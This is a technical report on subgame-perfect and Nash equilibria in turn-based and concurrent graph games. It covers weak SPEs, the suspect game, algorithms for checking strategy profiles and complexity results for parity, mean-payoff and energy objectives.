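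The proof for prefix-independent payoffs starts with the regions that no play can leave and in which every state is reachable from every other. In each region, the players agree to follow one play and to return to it after any deviation. A finite deviation only delays that play, so it changes nobody's payoff.

The proof next treats each region as a final state with a fixed outcome, and labels every other state with the final outcomes reachable from it. It deletes an outcome from a state if the player who moves there has a move after which every remaining outcome is better for that player. It also deletes outcomes that these deletions make unreachable. The hard part is to show that every state keeps at least one outcome.

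In the ending game above, both players' states start with two labels, "player 1 ends" and "player 2 ends". Player 2 prefers ending the game to letting player 1 end it, so the proof deletes "player 1 ends" at player 2's state. Passing now guarantees player 1 a payoff of 2, so the proof deletes "player 1 ends" at player 1's state too. Only "player 2 ends" remains, and it is the outcome of every weak SPE.

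The theorem does not extend to games with simultaneous moves. In the heads-or-tails game from the first section, the players choose once and the game then stays in a final state forever, so the payoffs are prefix-independent. Whatever the players plan, one of them gains by changing a single choice, so there is no weak SPE.

### What a weak SPE does not guarantee

The construction that guarantees that weak SPEs exist also produces some very bad ones. Bruyère and colleagues show that if every state is reachable from every other and payoffs are prefix-independent, every achievable outcome is the outcome of a weak SPE. We therefore learn almost nothing about how such a system will behave from knowing that it is in a weak SPE. For example, suppose a solar plant can switch between producing, with reward 1, and standing idle, with reward 0. Standing idle forever is a weak SPE with payoff 0, because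 producing for a finite time does not raise the long-run average.

Bruyère and colleagues suggest that weak SPEs may still be enough for designing systems, because something outside the game could deter endless deviation. A supervisor could punish each deviation with a small fixed probability, so a player who deviated forever would certainly be punished. If that probability is 1%, a player who deviates 500 times has less than a 1% chance of escaping punishment. They compare this to file-sharing protocols such as BitTorrent, which temporarily deny bandwidth to users who deviate.

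This works only if the supervisor can recognise deviations and impose a penalty larger than the gain. Otherwise, the restriction to finite deviations suits temporary faults much better than deliberate changes to software. An operator who replaces "always leave" with "always stay" makes one small edit to the program, but it changes the action after infinitely many histories, so a weak SPE gives no protection against it.

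Weak SPEs are safer to use for proving that a specification holds in all SPEs. Every SPE is a weak SPE, so a specification that holds in every weak SPE also holds in every SPE. But if some weak SPE violates the specification, the violation may be a false alarm, and games like the solar plant's will produce many false alarms.

Researchers also chose weak SPEs because, as Brice recounts, most attempts to find algorithms for SPEs in graph games failed for some time. That reason is now much weaker. Brice used the weak negotiation function to prove that the constrained existence problem for weak SPEs in mean-payoff games is NP-complete, as it is for ordinary SPEs.

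## Simultaneous moves and the problem of identifying who deviated

When players move at the same time, a game may have no equilibrium in pure (non-random) strategies. Players may also see that someone has deviated from the plan but be unable to tell who.

### Matching pennies

Game theorists call the heads-or-tails game from the first section "matching pennies". As a deterministic concurrent game, it has a starting state and two final states, "same" and "different".

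| Player 1 | Player 2 | Next state | Winner | Who gains by switching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| heads | heads | same | player 1 | player 2 |
| heads | tails | different | player 2 | player 1 |
| tails | heads | different | player 2 | player 1 |
| tails | tails | same | player 1 | player 2 |

In every row the loser would win by switching, so the game has no pure Nash equilibrium and therefore no pure SPE.

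A game can also have a Nash equilibrium but no SPE for this reason. Suppose player 1 first decides whether to play matching pennies, and both players get 1 if player 1 declines. Declining is a Nash equilibrium whatever the players plan to do with the pennies, because nobody can get more than 1. But an SPE would need a Nash equilibrium in the subgame after player 1 accepts, and there is none. By contrast, Bouyer and colleagues note that turn-based games with parity and similar objectives always have a pure Nash equilibrium.

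Matching pennies is also a building block in proofs. In one construction, a new player B joins any win-or-lose game and first plays a round of matching pennies against an existing player A. The round leads either into the game, where B wins whatever happens, or to a final state where A wins and B loses. No equilibrium ends in that final state, because B would switch and enter the game. If A were going to lose in the game, A would switch to reach the final state. The extended game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the original has one in which A wins. Repeating this for several players shows that deciding whether any equilibrium exists is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists in which chosen players win.

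If players may randomise, matching pennies has an equilibrium in which both toss a fair coin. However, some infinite concurrent games with Büchi objectives have no exact equilibrium even with randomisation. Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) report in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* that the constrained existence problem for Nash equilibria is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case, if either the players or the game itself may use chance. The same proof adapts to SPEs. For Nash equilibria, the problem is known to be decidable only when neither uses chance, as in the rest of this section.

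### One state, two possible culprits

Suppose processes 1 and 2 share a single request line to a controller, process 3. Each either raises the line or does nothing. The controller can detect that the line is up but not which process raised it.

| State | Choice | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| start | processes 1 and 2 both stay quiet | idle |
| start | at least one of them raises the line | alert |
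| alert | the controller grants the device to process 1 | grant 1 |
| alert | the controller grants the device to process 2 | grant 2 |
| alert | the controller resets the device | reset |

Apart from alert, the last four states in the right-hand column are final. Process 1 wins at grant 1, and process 2 at grant 2. The controller wins at every final state except reset, which destroys the controller's work.

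Suppose the designer wants both processes to stay quiet. The history is start, alert whichever process raises the line, so the controller has to respond to both deviations in the same way. Granting the device to process 2 would deter process 1 but reward process 2, and granting it to process 1 would do the reverse. Only a reset deters both. Staying quiet is a Nash equilibrium with the reset, but no Nash equilibrium leads to idle without it.

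If the controller could see the actions, it could grant the device to whichever process had stayed quiet. This would deter each process without a reset or any loss to the controller. Staying quiet would then be the outcome of an SPE.

Bouyer and colleagues point out that a model in which players see only states also covers games with visible actions, because a designer can include the latest joint choice in the state. In the request-line game, this would split the alert state into three, one for each way of raising the line.

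When actions are visible and nobody randomises, the other players know at once who deviated and can all punish that player. Randomised punishment is harder to organise. Henzinger and Thejaswini point out that the punishers may need to randomise but have no common source of randomness, so an algorithm cannot simply treat them as one opponent.

### How the suspect game works

The suspect game of Bouyer and colleagues turns the search for a pure Nash equilibrium into a turn-based game between two players, Eve and Adam. Given a play π of the original game, Eve tries to show that π is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium, and Adam tries to find a deviation that would make some player better off than in π.

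1. The round starts from a pair (s, P), where s is the current state and P is the set of suspects. At the beginning, P contains every player.
2. Eve proposes a joint choice m, with one action for each player.
3. Adam chooses the next state s′. If this is the state that m leads to, Adam "obeys" Eve.
4. A player stays in P only if that player could have caused the move from s to s′ by changing their own action in m and nobody else's.

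Write T for the transition function, and m[i → a] for the joint choice m with player i's action replaced by a. The new set of suspects is

P′ = {i in P : T(s, m[i → a]) = s′ for some action a available to i at s}.

If Adam obeys, P stays the same, because each player in it could have produced the move by keeping the proposed action. If Adam disobeys, P may shrink. It never grows, so it stops changing after finitely many rounds. Eve wins if every player who remains in P forever gets no more from the play than from π. She also wins if P becomes empty, because no single player could then have produced the play, and the Nash condition concerns only deviations by one player.

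In the request-line game, let π be the play that goes to idle, where process 1 and process 2 get 0 and the controller gets 1. Eve proposes that both processes stay quiet. If Adam moves to alert instead, P becomes {1, 2}, because the controller has no choice at the start. Eve now has three options:

- If she proposes granting the device to process 1 and Adam obeys, process 1 gets 1 instead of 0 while still a suspect, so Eve loses.
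- If she proposes granting it to process 2, she loses in the same way because of process 2.
- If she proposes a reset and Adam obeys, both suspects get 0 and Eve wins.

Adam could also answer the proposed reset by moving to grant 1. Only the controller could have caused that move, and the controller is not in P, so the set becomes empty and Eve wins.

In longer games, a later move may rule out one suspect but not another. If process 1 could have caused every move so far and process 2 could not, the suspect set P shrinks to {1}. Eve can then let process 2 win without losing the game herself.

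### Why it finds exactly the Nash equilibria

Bouyer and colleagues prove that π is the outcome of a pure Nash equilibrium exactly when the suspect game has a play that follows π, in which Adam always obeys and Eve has a winning strategy from every point.

Suppose first that such an equilibrium exists. After every history, Eve proposes the actions that the equilibrium prescribes. If a player remains a suspect forever, that player alone could have caused every move, so some change in that player's strategy produces the resulting play. By the Nash condition, the player does not gain from this change, so Eve wins.

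For the other direction, suppose Eve has the required strategies. We build a strategy profile in which, after each history, every player takes the action Eve proposes. The players can do this without seeing one another's actions, because the states visited and Eve's earlier proposals determine who is still a suspect. A player who deviates alone remains a suspect, and since Eve wins, that player does not gain.

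The argument relies on pure strategies. If a strategy tells a player to toss a coin and the result is heads, the other players cannot tell whether the player tossed the coin or chose heads beforehand, so they have no definite set of suspects. However, a player cannot gain by deviating randomly from a pure equilibrium, because a random deviation is a mixture of pure deviations, none of which is profitable.

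The theorem allows the original game to be infinite and the players to have any preferences over plays. It gives an algorithm only if we can solve the resulting game between Eve and Adam. For example, Bouyer and colleagues show that the existence of an equilibrium is undecidable for some objectives that compare how many times a play visits two sets of states, even in finite games.

### What it costs to find an equilibrium

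Bouyer and colleagues show that the reachable part of the suspect game is only polynomial in the size of the input, even though a game with k players has 2^k possible sets of suspects. This is because the input contains the full transition table, and anyone suspected of a deviation must have had at least two actions available. If ten players are suspects after one move, the table for that state must have at least 2^10 = 1,024 entries, which is also the number of subsets of those ten players. If the input encodes the table more compactly, constrained existence becomes PSPACE-hard even for reachability, safety and Büchi objectives.

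When players can only win or lose, Eve needs to worry only about the players who lose in π. For reachability objectives, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Guess a play that satisfies the payoff constraints, made up of an initial segment and a loop whose lengths are polynomial in the number of states.
2. Compute the positions from which Eve can avoid ever reaching the target of a losing player who is still a suspect.
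3. Check that the guessed play, with Adam obeying, stays within those positions.

Steps 2 and 3 take polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. For safety objectives, Eve must ensure that every losing suspect either visits a forbidden state or stops being a suspect. Computing all her winning positions could take exponential time, so the algorithm checks only the positions just after a deviation from the guessed play. There, the transition table is again large enough that tracking each suspect separately takes time polynomial in the table's size.

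Büchi objectives are easier because they depend only on which states a play visits infinitely often. The algorithm looks for sets of states that a play can keep visiting without leaving Eve's winning positions. It starts from large sets and splits those that fail a condition, so it examines only polynomially many.

| Objective | Deciding who can force a win in a two-player zero-sum game | Deciding whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists, with or without payoff constraints |
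| --- | --- | --- |
| Büchi | P-complete | P-complete |
| Reachability, safety, co-Büchi | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Parity | in both NP and coNP | complete for P with parallel NP queries |
| Muller | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

A Muller objective specifies exactly which combinations of states, or of colours assigned to them, may recur forever. The class "P with parallel NP queries" contains NP and consists of the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve using the answers to a single batch of NP queries.

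Constrained reachability is NP-hard even without simultaneous moves. Bouyer and colleagues encode a logical formula as a turn-based game in which one player chooses whether each variable is true or false. Each clause has its own player, who wins if the play visits a literal that makes the clause true. An equilibrium in which all the clause players win exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

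For parity objectives, hidden actions affect the complexity class. The constrained existence problem is in NP if players can observe actions, but hard for P with parallel NP queries if they can observe only states.

### Equilibria in which more players win

The Nash equilibrium that leads to idle leaves processes 1 and 2 without the device. Bhaduri (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games*, asks whether a game has better equilibria. He measures social welfare by the number of players who win. He calls an outcome Pareto optimal if there is no other play, equilibrium or not, in which all the same players win and at least one more does.

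Only the controller wins at idle, so idle has social welfare 1. It is not Pareto optimal, because the controller and process 1 both win at grant 1. Grant 1 has social welfare 2 and is Pareto optimal. It is also an equilibrium outcome, since process 1 can raise the line while the controller plans to grant it the device.

Requiring a minimum social welfare adds little difficulty, because an algorithm that guesses a play can count its winners. Bhaduri shows that the problem is in P for Büchi objectives, NP-complete for reachability, safety and co-Büchi, and PSPACE-complete for Muller. For parity, it is NP-hard and can be solved in polynomial time with parallel queries to an NP oracle.

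For Pareto optimality, he reports that the problem is in P for Büchi objectives and PSPACE-complete for Muller objectives. His upper bound for the other objectives is P^NP, which allows polynomially many NP queries that may depend on earlier answers. He also shows that the problem is NP-hard for reachability, safety and co-Büchi objectives.

The P^NP bounds need some caution, because Bhaduri compares numbers of winners in his proofs but sets of winners in his definition. Suppose one play makes A and B win, another makes only C win, and only the second comes from an equilibrium. The second play is Pareto optimal, since no play adds a winner to C, but an algorithm that looks for the largest number of winners would miss it. A direct algorithm can guess an equilibrium and use an NP query to check whether any play improves on it, but this gives a bound of NP^NP, which may be a larger class than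 P^NP. The Büchi result does not depend on this distinction, because the largest sets of winners come from the graph's strongly connected components, the regions in which every state is reachable from every other, and an algorithm can test each component in polynomial time.

Larsen, Štefaňák and Thaarup had already studied Pareto-optimal equilibria in concurrent games where every transition has a price for each player. A player's payoff depends on their total price before reaching a goal. They construct an automaton that accepts exactly the outcomes of pure Nash equilibria and use it to search for the Pareto-optimal ones. Deciding whether any equilibrium exists is NP-complete in their model.

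### What a version for SPEs would need

In the suspect game, Eve can propose any punishment, however much it hurts the punishers, because her winning condition covers only players who are still suspects. In the request-line game, she wins by proposing a reset. This threat is not credible, since the controller would get 0 from resetting and 1 from granting the device to either process. In every SPE, the controller grants the device to one of the processes after an alert, so at least one process has a reason to raise the line and the play never leads to idle.

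The suspect game can still rule out SPEs, because if no Nash equilibrium satisfies the payoff constraints, no SPE does either. But finding a Nash equilibrium does not prove that an SPE exists, as the optional game of matching pennies shows.

To capture SPEs, Eve would also have to respond to each deviation by announcing what every player will now get, then defending the new plan against further deviations by anyone, including the punishers.

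*Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations* (Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues, 2026) defines a game between Prover and Challenger for turn-based systems, extending a construction from Noémie Meunier's doctoral thesis. Prover announces payoffs and proposes a play one move at a time. Challenger either accepts each move or makes the player whose turn it is deviate. After a deviation, Prover announces new payoffs, which must be no better for the deviating player than those announced earlier. If deviations eventually stop, the play must match the latest announcement. If several players deviate infinitely often, Prover wins, because no single player's change of strategy could explain the play. If only one does, Prover wins unless that player gets a better payoff than those announced.

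The game applies when each player has finitely many possible payoffs and an automaton can recognise the plays that give each one. Bruyère and colleagues use it to show that the constrained existence problem for SPEs is EXPTIME-complete in this setting, even with two players. The corresponding problem for Nash equilibria is also EXPTIME-complete. If we fix the number of payoffs per player, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete for Nash equilibria but remains EXPTIME-complete for SPEs.

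With simultaneous moves, Prover would not always know who deviated, and so whose payoff to limit. After an alert in the request-line game, Prover would have to give both process 1 and process 2 no more than the 0 announced at the start. The controller could not have caused the alert, so it would be entitled to a new announcement, and it would reject any payoff below the 1 it can get by granting the device. No announcement satisfies all three players' conditions, so idle is not an SPE outcome. In general, Prover would have to remember, for each player, the payoffs announced since the last move that this player could not have caused alone.

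Nobody appears to have published a construction of this kind for concurrent games. Brice's algorithms, like the Prover game, are for turn-based games, and Bhaduri leaves SPEs to future work. The difficulty does not arise in checking whether a given complete strategy profile is an SPE, as Rajasekaran and Vardi do, because the algorithm can change one player's strategy at a time, so it is always clear who deviated.

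## Checking a given set of strategies

If the strategies in a profile are given as machines with finite memory, an algorithm can check whether the profile is an SPE by examining only finitely many cases. There are infinitely many histories, and infinitely many possible deviations after each one, but each machine has only finitely many states, so many histories leave it in the same state.

### The combined graph

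A combined state consists of the current game state and the memory state of every player's machine. When the players make a joint choice, the transition function gives the next game state, and each machine reads that state and updates its memory. The new game state and memory states form the next combined state, whether or not the players took the actions their machines prescribe.

If two histories end in the same combined state, the players have the same actions available after both, and the machines respond the same way to whatever follows. One test therefore covers every history that ends in that state. The algorithm for a deterministic concurrent game has four steps.

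1. Start from the initial combined state, follow every joint choice that the rules allow, and mark every combined state that this search reaches.
2. At each marked combined state, let all players follow their machines. This produces a single path, which eventually repeats, so the algorithm can read off each player's payoff. Call this the compliance value.
3. For each player i, build a graph in which i may take any available action while everyone else follows their machines. Player i's deviation value at a combined state is the best payoff on any infinite path that starts there.
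4. Reject the profile if some player's deviation value is higher than their compliance value at some marked combined state. Otherwise, accept it.

Step 1 allows arbitrary joint choices because an SPE must also specify an equilibrium after histories in which several players have deviated. Step 3 lets only one player depart from the given strategies because the Nash condition, which applies in every subgame, concerns deviations by one player at a time.

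Step 3 also covers deviations that no finite machine could carry out. With the other machines fixed, any strategy of player i produces one path in i's graph, and every path in that graph comes from some strategy. What the search looks for depends on the objective:

- For reachability, it looks for a path to the player's target. (Testing single changed moves would also be enough, by the one-shot principle.)
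- For safety, it looks for a path that leads to a loop and never visits a forbidden state.
- For parity, it looks for a reachable loop on which the least number is even.
- For mean-payoff, it looks for the reachable loop with the highest average reward.

Reachability and safety need one adjustment, because the history may already determine a player's payoff. When Rajasekaran and Vardi test a player with a reachability goal, they leave out every history that has already visited the target, since that player has already won. For safety, we can similarly leave out histories that have already visited a forbidden state. The algorithm must then repeat the marking for each player, but it needs no extra memory states.

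To check for a Nash equilibrium instead, we make the comparison in step 4 only at the initial combined state.

### The two channel profiles

In the jamming profile of the channel game, process 1 always sends and would jam after a collision, while process 2 always waits. In the resolving profile, both processes send and process 1 resolves collisions. All these strategies are stationary, so each machine has one memory state and the combined states are the game states. The search in step 1 marks all five game states.

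| State | Process | Jamming profile: compliance | Jamming profile: best deviation | Resolving profile: compliance | Resolving profile: best deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| c | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At x, y and b neither process has a choice, so the compliance and deviation values are equal.

The jamming profile fails only at c, for process 1. It therefore passes a Nash check, which covers only the two rows for s, but fails the SPE check. This failure also shows the designer that process 1 should resolve after the history s, c. The resolving profile passes every test.

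When strategies use memory, the same game state can appear in several combined states. Suppose each process uses two memory states to wait in the first round and send at s in every later round, and process 1 resolves collisions. Only six of the 20 possible combinations are reachable, because both machines switch memory after the first round and never switch back. State s appears in two of them, one where both processes wait and one where both send. Both processes get 1 from either version of s and from c, so this profile is also an SPE.

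### What the check costs

The combined graph has at most N = n·m₁·…·m_k states, where n is the number of game states and mᵢ is the number of memory states in the i-th machine. All four steps take time polynomial in the size of this graph. For stationary strategies N is just n, so the check takes polynomial time in the size of the game. The check also takes polynomial time if the input describes the whole profile by one machine, since N is then n times the number of that machine's memory states.

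The graph can be much larger if each player has a separate machine, as is usual in a concurrent system, where each component runs its own program. With 20 players and four memory states each, the machines have only 80 memory states in total, but there are 4²⁰ memory combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, for every game state.

An algorithm can avoid storing this graph. One combination of memory states in the example takes only 40 bits, and the algorithm can compute the successors of a combined state from the game and the machines when it needs them. To find out whether a profile with parity objectives fails, it can proceed as follows:

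1. Guess a player i and a path from the initial combined state, one move at a time, keeping only the current combined state. Stop at some combined state r.
2. Follow the machines from r for N moves, by which time the path has entered its loop. Follow them for another N moves and record the least of player i's numbers. If it is even, player i already wins and this guess fails.
3. Go back to r and guess a path on which only player i deviates. Store one combined state on it, then guess a way back to that combined state, recording the least number on the way. If this number is even, player i has a profitable deviation.

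At any moment, the algorithm stores a few combined states, a few numbers and a counter. The counter goes up to about N, so it needs about log₂ N bits. For mean-payoff objectives, the algorithm stores the length and total reward of each loop and compares the averages. By Savitch's theorem, a deterministic algorithm can replace the guessing and still use polynomial memory.

Checking an SPE is therefore in PSPACE for all four kinds of objective, even if the machines are given separately. This result appears to be unpublished for deterministic games with infinite plays, but it follows from the argument above. The closest published result is Rajasekaran and Vardi's PSPACE bound for reachability games with random moves and a fixed number of rounds. The search uses polynomial memory but may still take exponentially many steps.

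The size of the combined graph matters most when the game has a compact description. If k players each have at least two actions at the same state, an explicit transition table is exponential in k, so with two memory states per player the combined graph is only polynomially larger than the input. In a turn-based game the table may be small, and two memory states per player can then make the graph exponentially larger than the input.

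### Checking and finding Nash equilibria with automata as goals

We might expect checking a given profile to be easier than deciding whether an equilibrium exists. Rajasekaran and Vardi compare the two problems for Nash equilibria in *Nash Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Multiagent Concurrent Games* (2021) and *Verification and Realizability in Finite-Horizon Multiagent Systems* (2022).

In these games, each player picks a letter from their own alphabet in every round, and their joint choice becomes the new state. Each player's goal is a finite automaton that reads the play, and the player wins if the automaton accepts some finite beginning of the play. "Finite-horizon" refers to these goals. The play is infinite, and there is no fixed deadline for reaching a goal.

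The goals can be automata of three types:

- A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has exactly one next state for each letter.
- A nondeterministic one (NFA) may have several, and it accepts if at least one of its runs accepts.
- An alternating one (AFA) can also require several runs to accept together.

An NFA can be exponentially smaller than any equivalent DFA, and an AFA can be exponentially smaller than any equivalent NFA. AFAs are about as compact as formulas of LTLf, the version of linear temporal logic for finite sequences.

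In both papers, the task is to find Nash equilibria in which exactly the players in a fixed set W win. A designer can leave a malicious player out of W.

A profile has this property if it meets two conditions. When everyone complies, exactly the players in W must win, and no other player may have a deviation that wins. The 2021 paper handles these conditions separately to decide existence for DFA goals:

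1. For each player j outside W, solve a two-player game in which the others try to keep j's automaton from ever accepting, even if j deviates.
2. Run all the goal automata in parallel, allowing only joint choices that keep every player outside W from being able to force a win.
3. Search for a play on which every automaton in W accepts.

The automaton for steps 2 and 3 is exponentially large, but an algorithm can search it on the fly. Rajasekaran and Vardi prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete. They get the lower bound by a reduction from the problem of deciding whether several DFAs accept a common word.

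The 2022 paper extends the existence results to NFAs and AFAs and also studies checking, with a separate strategy machine for each player. For players in W, the algorithm follows the play and waits for their automata to accept. For each of the others, it searches the graph in which only that player deviates. The results are:

| Goals | Does an equilibrium with exactly the winners W exist? | Is a given profile such an equilibrium? |
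| --- | --- | --- |
| DFA | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| NFA | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| AFA | 2EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Compact goals thus make deciding existence harder but do not change the complexity class of checking. To check a profile, we look for a single path that a player's automaton accepts, and if the automaton is nondeterministic, we can guess its run along with the path. When we decide whether an equilibrium exists, the other players must block every accepting run of a deviating player's automaton, whatever that player does next. Rajasekaran and Vardi therefore first convert each goal to a DFA, which can be exponentially larger than an NFA and doubly exponentially larger than an AFA.

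To check a profile with AFA goals, the algorithm converts each goal only to an NFA. It tests one player at a time, which avoids building the product of all the NFAs. If there are 10 players and each goal grows to 2²⁰ states (about a million), each test needs only one of these NFAs. Their product would have 2²⁰⁰ states.

The proof that checking is PSPACE-hard uses players to simulate a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer. Each player represents one cell of the machine's tape and computes its next symbol from its own symbol and those of its neighbours. The players' goals require the computation to start correctly and end by accepting, so all players win exactly when the machine accepts. Winners have no reason to deviate, so the difficulty in this construction comes entirely from computing what happens when everyone follows the given strategies.

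A similar construction shows that checking an SPE is PSPACE-hard too, even in turn-based games. The tape players announce their symbols one at a time and always get a payoff of 0. An added player decides once, at the start, whether to run the computation, and wins either by declining or if the computation runs and accepts. In the profile to be checked, this player runs the computation and the tape players simulate it correctly. If the computation accepts, nobody can gain by deviating in any subgame, since the added player never moves again and the others always get 0. If it does not accept, the added player gains by declining. The profile is therefore an SPE exactly when the Turing machine accepts, so checking an SPE with separate machines is PSPACE-complete.

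Checking a profile is not always in a lower complexity class than deciding whether an equilibrium exists. The DFA row of the table is one example. Another is turn-based games in which a player's preferences are given by an automaton that reads two plays side by side and accepts if the player prefers the second. These preferences need not come from numerical payoffs and may be cyclic. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2026), in *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences*, report an earlier result that checking whether a finite-memory profile is a Nash equilibrium is PSPACE-complete in these games. They prove that deciding existence is also PSPACE-complete, improving on the best earlier upper bound of 2EXPTIME.

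### One machine for many profiles

So far each machine has prescribed exactly one action in every situation. For turn-based games, Brice and colleagues solve the more general checking problem in which the machine may leave choices open. They suggest applying this to protocols for contract signing and fair exchange.

A single nondeterministic machine for all the players describes the set of permitted profiles. After each history, the machine may allow several moves, and a profile is compatible with the machine if it always picks one of them. A profile may pick differently after different histories, so even a small machine can have infinitely many compatible profiles, including some that no finite-memory machine could carry out.

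For example, after a collision in the channel game, only process 1 has a choice, so this part of the game is turn-based. Suppose a protocol, described by a machine with one memory state, allows process 1 to jam or resolve in every round. In one compatible profile process 1 resolves immediately, and in another it jams forever, so not every compatible profile is an equilibrium.

Brice and colleagues look for such failures with a "deviation game", which simulates a compliant run and a deviating run in parallel. A play of the SPE version goes as follows:

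1. Choose a player i who will deviate.
2. Move through the original game to the point where the deviation begins, using any moves that the rules allow. The machine updates its memory along the way.
3. At a state where i moves, split into two runs. In the compliant run, i makes a move that the machine allows. In the deviating run, i makes a different move.
4. Continue both runs in parallel. In the compliant run, every player makes moves that the machine allows. In the deviating run, i moves freely while everyone else makes moves that the machine allows.

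In the Nash version, every move before the split must be one that the machine allows.

The deviation game also has two players called Adam and Eve, but their roles differ from those in the suspect game. Adam gets player i's payoff from the compliant run, and Eve gets player i's payoff from the deviating run. Eve makes all the choices, so solving the game means searching a graph. Some compatible profile fails to be an equilibrium exactly when Eve gets more than Adam on some path.

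The two runs can use different moves allowed by the machine, even at the same game state, because their histories differ after the split and a strategy can depend on the history.

The search covers infinitely many profiles, but the size of the graph is only polynomial in the sizes of the game and the machine. With 10 game states, 5 memory states and 3 players, there are at most 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 positions before the split. After the split, a position records a game state and a memory state for each of the two runs, which adds at most 50 × 50 × 3 = 7,500 positions.

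In the collision example, Eve can keep the compliant run at c forever by jamming each time, while the deviating run resolves and goes to b. Adam gets 0 and Eve gets 1, so the check rejects the protocol.

Now suppose the protocol allows at most two rounds of jamming after a collision. The machine needs three memory states to count them. Every compliant run from any history reaches b, so process 1 always gets a payoff of 1 and the check accepts the protocol.

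The protocol no longer passes the check if process 1 wants its message delivered as soon as possible. In a quantitative reachability game, a player who first reaches the target after n moves gets 1/(1 + n), and a player who never reaches it gets 0. If moves are counted from the collision, process 1 gets 1/2 by resolving it immediately and 1/3 by jamming once first. The protocol fails because it allows this delay, which process 1 would rather avoid.

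### How hard the search is for each payoff

The remaining problem is to find a path on which Eve gets more than Adam. Simple graph algorithms can do this in polynomial time for four of the five kinds of payoff that Brice and colleagues study.

For parity objectives, the algorithm looks for a loop on which Adam's least number is odd and Eve's is even. It tries every pair of an odd number for Adam and an even number for Eve. For each pair, it deletes the positions where either player's number is lower than the one chosen for that player, then looks for a loop on which both chosen numbers occur.

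For quantitative reachability, the check looks for a path that reaches Eve's target without having visited Adam's. Such a path means that the deviating run reaches player i's target earlier than the compliant run does.

For mean-payoff objectives, the method gives each move a weight equal to Adam's reward minus Eve's and looks for a loop with a negative total weight. Eve's average reward on such a loop is higher than Adam's, so repeating it forever gives her the higher payoff. The Bellman–Ford shortest-path algorithm detects such loops. A similar algorithm works for discounted sums.

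The fifth kind of payoff is an energy objective. Each move adds to or subtracts from a player's store of some resource, such as fuel or money. The player starts with 0, wins if the total never falls below 0, and loses otherwise. The results depend on whether the machine is deterministic, in which case it describes a single profile.

| Payoff | Nash, deterministic machine | Nash, nondeterministic machine | SPE, either kind of machine |
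| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Quantitative reachability | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Mean-payoff | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Discounted sum | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Energy | polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

These polynomial bounds are consistent with the PSPACE-hardness results because Brice and colleagues take as input one machine for the whole profile, whereas the hardness proofs use a separate machine for each player. Combining separate machines into one can make the input exponentially larger, so the bounds do not give a designer who starts from 20 separate programs a check that runs in time polynomial in the size of those programs.

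### Why energy objectives are harder

Energy objectives are harder to check because a combined state doesn't include a player's remaining energy. Two histories can end in the same game state with the same memory but leave a player with different amounts of energy, so a deviation may help after one history but not the other.

The history also affects other payoffs, but it doesn't change whether complying or deviating is better. With discounted sums, it adds the same amount to both payoffs and scales all later rewards by the same factor. With quantitative reachability, it delays both runs equally.

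Brice and colleagues prove that the energy problem is coNP-hard by reducing subset sum to it. Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target t. In their game, player 1 decides for each number in turn whether to give player 2 that much energy. Player 2 then chooses between two final states, one where player 2 needs at least t units of energy to win and one where player 2 needs at least t + 1. The machine sends player 2 to the state that requires t + 1.

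Player 2 loses either way with fewer than t units and wins either way with more than t. With exactly t, player 2 loses by complying but would win by deviating. The profile is therefore an SPE if and only if no selection of the numbers adds up to t.

For example, with the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11, player 1 can give 3 and 8. Player 2 then has 11 units, so the profile is not an SPE. With the target 9, the profile is an SPE, because the possible totals are 0, 3, 5, 8, 11, 13 and 16, and none of these is 9. With 30 numbers, there are over a billion selections, and all lead to the same combined state.

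A deterministic Nash check avoids this problem because the machine fixes which numbers player 1 gives. The algorithm follows the resulting play to find who loses. For each loser, it then searches in polynomial time for a winning path in the graph where only that player deviates. If the machine leaves player 1's choices open, even a Nash check must consider every selection.

The problem is in coNP because two thresholds can summarise what happens after a deviation begins. For each possible split between a compliant and a deviating run, an algorithm computes the highest energy level at which the compliant run can lose and the lowest at which the deviating run can win. The profile or protocol fails if some history reaches the split with an energy level that is at most the first threshold and at least the second. The history can be any that the rules allow in an SPE check, but must follow the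 machine in a Nash check. Deciding whether such a history exists is in NP because it amounts to a reachability problem for a one-counter machine.

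## Whether an equilibrium exists, and the first algorithms for deciding it

The checks in the previous section start from a given strategy profile. A designer without one needs to know whether the game has an SPE and, if so, whether some SPE has acceptable payoffs. Games with simultaneous moves may have no pure equilibrium, as matching pennies shows, so the results below are for turn-based games on finite graphs. In these games, whether an SPE exists depends on the payoffs.

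| Payoff | Does every game have an SPE? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reachability, safety, parity, energy | Yes | Ummels's theorem for win-or-lose objectives |
| Discounted rewards, reaching a target quickly | Yes | Payoffs are continuous at infinity |
| Mean-payoff | No | Solan and Vieille's counterexample |

### Why parity games always have one

Michael Ummels proved in 2006 that every turn-based parity game has an SPE. Ummels (2010), in *Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, gives the proof for all Borel objectives, a very broad class that includes every win-or-lose objective in this report. For parity games on finite graphs, the proof amounts to a procedure that deletes moves:

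1. For each player i, suppose that all the others form a coalition against i. Find the states from which i can still force a win, and a stationary strategy that does so.
2. At each of these states that i controls, delete every move except the one that this strategy takes.
3. Repeat with the remaining moves until a round deletes nothing.

Each deletion limits what a coalition can do, so new winning states may appear in later rounds. In the signing example, Barthélémy can force a win once Adélaïde has signed, so the first round deletes his option to refuse. Adélaïde cannot force a win in that round, because he might still refuse. In the second round, signing wins for her because he can no longer refuse, so the procedure deletes her option not to sign.

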